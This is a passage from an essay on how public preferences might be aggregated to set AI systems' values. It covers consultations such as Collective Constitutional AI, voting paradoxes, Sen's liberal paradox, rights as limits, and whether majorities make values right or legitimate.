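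The generative social choice result is compatible with deep disagreement, since people who want opposite things can each be represented by a different statement. Of the four, only the Habermas Machine study measured people's views moving closer together. Its participants discussed the question through the system. Deliberation may also make rankings easier to aggregate, as List and colleagues found in Deliberative Polls.

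### Where organisers shaped the result

Organisers of a public consultation have some of the same discretion as companies that choose raters for RLHF, and can use it at a few more points in the process.

- **Starting material.** Huang and colleagues think their 21 opening statements made little difference, since 275 remained at the end. That is plausible, but the opening statements also showed people what kind of rule to propose. OpenAI had more control because participants could rank only the answers it supplied, although they could also write their own criteria.
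- **Filtering.** About three quarters of the statements submitted in Collective Constitutional AI didn't survive moderation. Most of the criteria were uncontroversial, but excluding rules that the model couldn't carry out also removed demands that the public might have wanted to make of the company.
- **Cutoffs.** The 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution determined how many of the public's ideas got in. In generative social choice, the number of statements determines how large a minority must be to get its own.
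- **Translation.** Anthropic's researchers reworded principles by hand, while OpenAI relied on a model's interpretation of the Model Spec, and a different model could have found different disagreements.

Huang and colleagues had several people merge statements independently and then settle differences by consensus. They published the votes and code, so anyone can rerun the selection with a different cutoff. They suggest testing how sensitive the result is to such choices but did not do so themselves. OpenAI also published its participants' responses, but outsiders cannot rerun its internal review.

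The small group had the most power during that review, because it could reject what the participants wanted after seeing it. Anthropic had the same power, and used only a little of the public constitution in its products. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale, which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens get. Consulting people without any obligation to act on their answers falls in the middle, under "tokenism". Beltoft and colleagues don't consider such consultation illegitimate, but they want organisers to state which kind of participation they are offering.

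Participants also had no say in many earlier decisions. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify points throughout development at which people could vote, including whether to build a system for a particular use, which data to collect, who labels it, and what the training should reward. A few people at each company usually make these decisions now. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a council of citizens, advised by experts, could decide how much weight each group's preferences get at each stage. Someone would still have to set up the council and choose its experts.

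## Should aggregated preferences set an AI system's values at all?

The companies and researchers who consulted the public mostly assumed that people's combined views should shape an AI system. Several philosophers and AI researchers doubt this, or think preferences are the wrong thing to combine.

### The case for aggregation

One argument for aggregation, based on equal standing, is that a widely used chatbot affects people who had no part in designing it, so it seems fair to give them a say. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the procedural justification and quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2004 that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

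Another argument for using aggregated preferences is that nobody has the authority to settle moral questions for everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, says that each major Western moral theory either has implications that seem badly wrong in some cases or leaves too much open. Even if we were sure one of them was true, he argues, we couldn't expect to persuade everyone by evidence and argument, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree.

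Aggregation can also make developers more accountable. If a company publishes the votes and the rule for combining them, outsiders can rerun the count and object to a particular step, which they can't do with a private judgement by a few employees.

Baum lists two weaker reasons for aggregating preferences. Some designers may turn to public opinion to avoid thinking about ethics themselves, and others expect a large crowd to choose better values than a few people would. But calling the crowd's values "better" requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd, and the procedural justification was supposed to avoid imposing one.

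### Choices that come before any vote

Baum's main objection is that a vote can't settle whose values count, how to measure them or how to combine them, because people must answer these questions before they can hold a vote.

Aggregating preferences requires deciding whose preferences count. A self-driving car could learn how fast to drive from its passengers, but everyone else has to live with the pollution. Baum cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whichever Twitter users talked to it, and they soon taught it obscenities. Leaving out children excludes about a quarter of humanity, and it could change what a chatbot says, because young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Leaving out dangerous psychopaths requires a definition of madness, and such definitions have changed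 a lot over the centuries. Future generations, who may vastly outnumber us, can't be surveyed.

A vote on which voting rule to use can produce the same cycle as a vote on the answers. Suppose the 100 people in the three-group example choose between three rules. Instant runoff picks A, Borda picks B, and a two-stage majority vote, first between A and B and then between the winner and C, picks C. If people care only about the result, they rank the rules as they rank the answers. So 55 prefer instant runoff to Borda, 75 prefer Borda to the two-stage vote, and 70 prefer the two-stage vote to instant runoff.

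A different Baum, Kevin Baum, and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that pooling people's judgements doesn't remove the moral decisions, but moves them to places where they are harder to see. Their example is a content-moderation system that has to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child who is still alive today. Suppose three moderators agree that it should stay up only if it is historically important and does the woman no serious harm:

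| Moderator | Important? | Harmless? | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The photograph stays up if the group votes on the reasons but comes down if it votes on the verdict, a conflict philosophers call the discursive dilemma. A developer who collects only overall verdicts, as in the basic form of RLHF, has already chosen to decide by the vote on the verdict.

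The usual reply is that every method has this problem, since a developer who writes the values directly also has to decide whose interests count. Baum agrees, but still thinks the objection strengthens the case for choosing an ethical view in advance. That seems to go too far, because deciding who votes gives a developer less power than deciding every answer. The developer can also check whether other defensible choices would give the same result, as they would if enough people put the same answer first. Electorates can even correct who gets to vote, as when electorates of men gave women the vote, though nothing guaranteed that they would.

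### Principles that people can share

Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people can endorse despite their different moral outlooks. He considers three ways of doing so.

**Overlapping consensus** is the philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on the same principles for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics in 2019 and found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but deep disagreement about what these principles required. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus. Among human rights,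 rights not to be harmed have wide support but give little guidance about what a system should aim for, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

In Rawls's "veil of ignorance" thought experiment, people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and might require AI to do most for the worst-off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* adds that the public can judge principles more easily than large datasets of individual choices.

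The veil would help with the vote on voting rules, because people who didn't know which group they belonged to couldn't pick the rule that made their group's choice win. But it doesn't settle how to combine their interests. Harsanyi used a similar device to argue for adding up everyone's welfare with equal weights, since someone with an equal chance of being anybody would want the highest average. Rawls thought people would protect themselves against the worst position. In one version of the three-group example, Harsanyi's attitude to risk leads to chatbot B, the best on average, and Rawls's leads to chatbot C, the best for the worst-off group.

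Gabriel doubts that a system should continuously add up people's preferences, partly because the sum ignores how benefits are distributed. He is more sympathetic to voting on high-level principles after public discussion, though he admits that this vote could also run into the paradoxes of voting.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling criticise two popular targets for alignment: following human intentions, and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and have the wrong kind of justification. They want alignment to be understood instead as treating people's claims fairly. For example, if a user asks a chatbot to write a false review of a rival's café, the user has some claim to the chatbot's help, but the café's owner has a claim not to be lied about.

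Gabriel and Keeling say that the right target is whatever principles come out of fair processes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a similar position and allows the principles to vary with local customs and with what people use the system for. Both views depend heavily on what counts as a fair process. Under Gabriel's 2020 criteria, a fair process should give nobody an arbitrary advantage, include everyone willing to cooperate, and produce detailed principles that people still support after seeing them in practice. Collective Constitutional AI found wide agreement on general principles, but it would probably have had difficulty producing principles as detailed as these criteria require.

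### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are useful evidence of people's values but a poor substitute for them.

One reason for doubt is that people's answers depend on the question they are asked. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write out copyrighted stories, most may say yes without necessarily thinking the chatbot should do it. Counting labels equally can also cause harm. If most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their labels will learn to treat the tropes as harmless. Gabriel, drawing on Amartya Sen, adds that people who have always had very little may learn to want very little.

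Preferences can also be incomplete. Suppose a woman can't say whether a gentle answer or a frank one is better. If she thought they were exactly equal, correcting a typo in the gentle one should make her prefer it. Often it wouldn't, and in those cases she didn't think they were equal. A reward model can't represent this, because it gives each answer a single number, and one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

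Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms for its role. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit when it is unsure what a user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, and avoid harming others on the user's behalf. RLHF already does something like this when raters judge which answer is more truthful, because they are applying a standard rather than choosing the answer they would like to read.

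They want the people affected to negotiate these norms. They argue that this is more realistic than building one system to maximise humanity's combined preferences, because no company has an incentive to build an impartial system, and whoever controlled one would have enormous power. It should also be easier to agree on a limited set of norms than on a scale that compares everyone's preferences.

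They don't reject aggregation entirely. They distinguish the rule a developer uses from the goal that rule serves, and think different rules can suit different goals. For example, a developer might give copyright holders a veto over copying, or give more weight to the annotators most affected by a type of harm.

### What happens when negotiators disagree

Defenders of aggregation can reply that negotiation also needs a rule for disagreement. Suppose the three groups negotiate, and the chatbot follows a default until everyone agrees to change it. If the default is to take a stance (A), the 30 who like A best will refuse any change. Likewise, the 45 will protect B if that is the default, and the 25 will protect C. So the developer who sets the default decides the result. Appealing to the assistant's role doesn't help, since the groups disagree about what a good assistant does when someone asks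 about abortion.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that if a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can have its own system, as with personalised models. Where people can't negotiate, they suggest that developers could use the norms those people would have agreed to. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, similarly suggest that impartial deliberation could identify principles for AI. When a system does affect outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards, because everyone loses from serious conflict.

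The first answer seems right but incomplete. The second requires someone to predict an agreement that never took place, and the three groups would probably predict different agreements. The third covers only the worst outcomes.

But negotiation has an advantage over a vote on a single question, because people can trade. The 25 might accept balanced answers on abortion if the chatbot stayed silent about religion, which the others might not mind. When no trade is available, the choice is still between keeping the default and using a voting rule.

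### Sen's liberal paradox

Some choices seem to belong to one person, whatever others want. Sen's example, which Mishra quotes, is that you should be able to have pink walls even if most people would rather see white ones. In 1970 Sen proved that giving even two people a final say of this kind can conflict with following preferences that everyone shares.

Mishra's example of two raters and three statements about a political party had no conflict as he set it up, but it does if we change which rater decides what. Their rankings are:

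| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | "It's complicated" | "Not fascist" |
| Second choice | "Fascist" | "It's complicated" |
| Third choice | "Not fascist" | "Fascist" |

Give Rater 1 the final say between "fascist" and "not fascist", and Rater 2 the final say between "not fascist" and "it's complicated".

1. Rater 1 prefers "fascist" to "not fascist", which rules out "not fascist".
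2. Rater 2 prefers "not fascist" to "it's complicated", which rules out "it's complicated".
3. Both prefer "it's complicated" to "fascist", so unanimity rules out "fascist".

No statement is left. The two raters' pairs overlap in this example, but the same thing can happen when they don't. Suppose one person decides between W and X, and another between Y and Z. The first ranks the options Z, W, X, Y, and the second ranks them X, Y, Z, W. The first person's choice of W rules out X, and the second's choice of Y rules out Z. Everyone prefers Z to W and X to Y, so W and Y are ruled out too.

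Sen's theorem doesn't rely on independence, so giving that up, as the Borda rule does, is no help here. Something else has to give, and there are two well-known suggestions:

- **Discount preferences about other people's business.** Sen suggested that unanimity should carry less weight when it relies on such preferences. Gabriel makes a related point about AI. If a system automatically counts people's views of other people's sexuality, it may end up restricting those people's freedom.
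- **Let people give up their say.** Gibbard proposed this in 1974. If the raters use only their own rights, "fascist" wins, which is Rater 2's last choice. If Rater 2 gives up his right, "it's complicated" wins, and both raters are better off.

It is also doubtful that either rater has a right to decide what a shared chatbot tells everyone about a political party, which is much less private than the colour of a wall. Another of Mishra's cases fits Sen's idea better. A student using a classroom chatbot may not want to see language that she considers racist, and a personalised chatbot could respect that without changing what other students see.

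### Rights as fixed limits

Rights can also restrict what people vote on. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over the general good, and Robert Nozick called them "side-constraints" on pursuing it. For an AI system, this might mean that no majority could vote to have a chatbot help harass a minority. Such rights would also limit the damage from malicious preferences, which a vote or a welfare sum counts like any others.

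Choosing the list of rights can decide the result. In the three-group example, a right that excluded A would make B win by 75 to 25. Excluding B would make C win by 70 to 30, and excluding C would make A win by 55 to 45. Each exclusion removes the cycle and could sound principled. Someone could argue for excluding A because users have a right not to face moral pressure, or for excluding C because users have a right to information.

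If people vote on the list of rights, the majority can remove the ones meant to restrain it. Many democracies deal with this by requiring a very large majority to change their constitutions. That also protects bad provisions, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices.

He also points out that training systems to maximise a score may not reliably make them respect rights. If an answer's reward is reduced by 5 for violating a right, the answer's odds fall by a factor of about 148 in the formula for RLHF's ideal result with β set to 1. The odds never reach zero, and a high enough reward for other qualities would cancel the penalty. A developer who wants a firm limit therefore needs something besides the reward, such as a separate filter, though filters make mistakes too.

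### What people would want if they knew more

People's preferences can depend on false beliefs. Someone may prefer a chatbot's medical advice because it sounds confident, and would change their mind if they knew it was wrong. Gabriel therefore considers aligning AI with what people would want if they were rational and well informed. Yudkowsky's more ambitious version, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a very powerful AI system work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. Baum notes that Yudkowsky would let the system defer to people's actual votes only once those people had grown wise enough.

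Better information doesn't guarantee better values. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that someone can be fully informed, reason perfectly well about how to get what they want, and still want to hurt people. Kant and others have argued that rationality also requires worthwhile aims, but philosophers disagree about which aims those are. Well-informed people may also disagree, in which case we still need an aggregation rule.

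It is also hard to check what people would want if they knew more. In the three-group example, one swap in a single group's ranking was enough to make any of the three answers win. A developer could therefore get any of the three by claiming that one group would make the necessary swap if it knew more. To get B, for instance, the developer could claim that the 25 would prefer a balanced answer to a stance.

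Researchers can test small claims of this kind. They could predict how people's rankings would change after reading certain facts, then give the facts to a random sample and check the prediction. Deliberative Polls do something similar. But nobody can run this test for people who know everything relevant and have thought about it for a thousand years. Even people's current preferences are uncertain, because very different aims can explain the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations does not solve this problem. Simplicity cannot even rule out the theory that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

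If an AI system overrides a vote on the grounds that people who understood more would agree with it, the system becomes the kind of moral authority that aggregation was meant to avoid.

### Does a majority make a value right?

People who say that AI should follow the majority could mean that majority support makes a value right, that it is evidence that the value is right, or that it makes acting on the value legitimate even if the value is wrong.

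The claim that majorities make values right is hard to defend. It implies that slavery was right wherever most people supported it, and that abolitionists were wrong until most people agreed with them. It also gives contradictory answers in the three-group example, where A would be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Gabriel argues more generally that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they may be mistaken. Some philosophers hold that agreement under ideal conditions makes principles right, but on that view an actual vote is only evidence of what people would agree to under those conditions.

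The claim that majorities provide evidence is more plausible, and Condorcet's jury theorem supports it if people judge independently and are each right more often than not. But if each of 101 people is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 2% of the time. On factual questions, we can check people's past answers to see whether they are right more often than not, but moral questions have no agreed answers to check against. People who grew up with the same prejudices also don't judge independently, so a million of them may provide little more evidence than a few.

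A majority decision can be legitimate even if it is wrong. Someone can think a law is mistaken and still accept that parliament had the authority to pass it. Gabriel argues that voting might give principles for AI similar authority because it treats people as equals, lets more of them live under rules they support, and means they have actually endorsed the principles. He thinks this matters most for systems that make decisions on a national or international scale.

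Current training methods don't obviously meet this standard. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) argue that none of crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI provides enough evidence or legitimacy to justify a system's answers on matters of reasonable moral disagreement. Paid raters can supply useful information, but the public didn't choose them. A consultation can also supply useful information, but the company may be free to reject its results.

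One alternative is to let moral experts decide. Kevin Baum and Andre Steingrüber (2025) compare this with democratic approaches in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* and conclude that neither may be enough alone. They favour combining expert judgement with public participation, along with safeguards against any one group monopolising AI. For instance, experts could explain the likely effects of a rule on how an AI answers questions about abortion, and the public could decide whether to adopt it. But someone would have to decide who counts as an expert, and moral expertise is harder to test than expertise in medicine or engineering.
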